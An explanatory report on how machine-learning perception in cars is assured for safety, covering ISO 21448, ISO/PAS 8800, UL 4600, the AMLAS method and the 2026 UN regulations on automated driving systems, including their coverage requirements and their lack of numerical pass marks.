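Besides retraining, the engineers can add a second sensor, change the tracker or stop offering the function on wet nights. Whichever they choose, they have to repeat the earlier tests with the new version.

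### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main car safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a computer fault. But a neural network can be dangerous even when everything works as designed, for example when a detector misses a person in a dark coat. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

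ISO 21448 groups scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testers verify that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones in a step called validation. According to Borg and colleagues, a newly found hazardous scenario becomes a known one, and the developer changes the system if the remaining risk is too high. The umbrella, for example, was in the unknown group until the car encountered it. The person in the dark coat belongs in the known group and in the offline test set.

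Offline tests are best at measuring known problems, because somebody has to choose and label the recordings. To find unknown scenarios, developers rely more on road driving, shadow mode and simulators that vary scenes automatically. ISO 21448 also calls for an estimate of the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. This is the hardest part of the argument, because a long drive without a surprise gives only an upper limit on that risk.

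ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish before experts reach the full agreement needed for a standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should derive the requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, manage training and test data as part of the safety work, and keep checking the component after release. The braking example derives a requirement in this way when it goes from a 28-metre recognition distance to a 98% success rate.

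UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists the subjects the safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but does not prescribe particular tests or scores. A developer could therefore follow it with very different mixtures of offline and online evidence, as long as the developer explains in the safety case why the mixture is enough.

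The method that separates the two kinds of test most clearly is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York. SMIRK's safety case follows its six stages:

1. Decide which safety requirements of the whole system the machine-learning component has to meet.
2. Turn these into requirements for the network, such as a miss rate within a given distance.
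3. Specify, collect and check the data, divided into development, internal test and verification sets.
4. Train the network and test it on the internal test data.
5. Verify the network on data that has not influenced its training in any way.
6. Put the network into the system and test whether the system meets its safety requirements in its intended conditions.

The fifth stage of AMLAS consists mainly of offline testing, and the sixth requires running the network inside the system. In SMIRK, the network's failures to detect the construction worker appeared in the fifth stage, and the two collisions appeared in the sixth. Under AMLAS, developers also record the network's known errors so that other parts of the car can allow for them.

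ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is about qualifying virtual test environments, which means showing that a simulator is good enough for the tests a developer wants to run in it. A simulator with crude images might qualify for checking stopping distances, but not for measuring how early the detector finds a person in the rain.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle rules approved two regulations on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover systems that do all of the driving within their operational design domain, including ones that can ask a person to take over. They don't cover functions that only assist a driver, such as the one in the braking example.

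The two regulations share most of their technical content but have different legal effects. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into national rules.

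No. 185 is not yet in force as of early December 2026. Under the 1958 agreement behind it, the forum's vote only starts a waiting period. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, still calls the regulation a draft. It will count as adopted, and take effect at once, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of the notice, so the earliest date is around January 30, 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a period of roughly a month, which does not fit the notice. No. 157, the regulation on automated lane keeping, also took six months, from a notice in July 2020 to its entry into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record.

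The Global Technical Regulation sets no such date for the countries that voted for it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must tell the UN forum if it decides it cannot. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. China told a UN working group that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

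Both regulations require the following from a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for handling safety from development until the cars leave service
- a safety case that shows the system poses no unreasonable risk
- evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests, with proof that the simulation tools are credible
- monitoring of the cars in service, with reports to the authorities
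- equipment in the car that records safety-relevant data.

A manufacturer can use a network's scores on labelled recordings to support a claim about perception. Scoring a network this way is not by itself one of the three kinds of test, though, and the scores would not replace tests of the car's behaviour.

Manufacturers also have to show that their tests cover the operational design domain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of No. 185. The safety case has to explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios and which metrics and targets it used to judge coverage. The assessor then checks whether the virtual, track and road results together are sufficient. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the quoted text allows one kind of test to fill a gap in another.

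For a driverless car's braking function, coverage would mean showing that the test scenarios include wet nights, hidden pedestrians, speeds up to the limit, and cases where the car leaves its intended conditions. This would not show that the car is safe in scenarios between the tested ones.

### Few pass marks

The UN rules set few numerical requirements for a car's performance. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted them, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reproduces the session reports containing this remark.

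Sidley points out that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. One provision reads, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No test can show that a car will never cause a collision, so the manufacturer has to propose a measurable version of this requirement, such as a failure rate with a confidence level, and persuade the assessor that it is strict enough.

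The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this comparison is not sufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent evaluation. The risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, than in the EU, where an authority must approve them before sale.

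The main argument for flexible rules is that one number rarely suits every system. In the braking example, a car on a wet road must recognise a pedestrian from 13 metres away if it is limited to 30 km/h, and from 50 metres away if it travels at 70 km/h. A fixed 50-metre rule would reject a safe, slow shuttle, and a 13-metre rule would accept a faster car that could not stop in time. Developers can also train towards a fixed test, as they have done with open-loop planning scores, until the score is a poor measure of driving in general.

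These objections apply to a rule that sets a single number, but one could instead set the formula and the acceptable failure rate and let the distance depend on speed. In a survey that Consumer Reports cites, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving cars, and another 20% supported it somewhat. Such a test would check that a car detects and responds to people, vehicles and other objects as well as a human driver would.

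Regulators have set pass marks for simpler systems. As issued in 2024, NHTSA's US rule on automatic emergency braking requires ordinary cars with a driver to brake for pedestrians at speeds of up to 45 mph, in daylight and in the dark. The tests use dummies on a track and measure what the whole car does, so they apply equally to cars with cameras, radar or both. But the track scenarios are few and known in advance, and a car that passes could still miss a person in an unusual coat.

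Under the UN rules, an authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor may choose scenarios based on the manufacturer's safety claims and may run them in a simulator, within the simulator's capabilities. A small number of such tests is more likely to reveal a common failure than a rare one. If a car fails in 5% of the scenarios an assessor might pick, 20 randomly chosen tests have a 64% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it fails in 0.1%, the chance is 2%.

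The International Automobile Federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. The UN group is still working on guidance, with examples, on how authorities should judge simulators, safety cases and confirmatory tests. Until that guidance is settled, two authorities could disagree about whether the same detection results are good enough.
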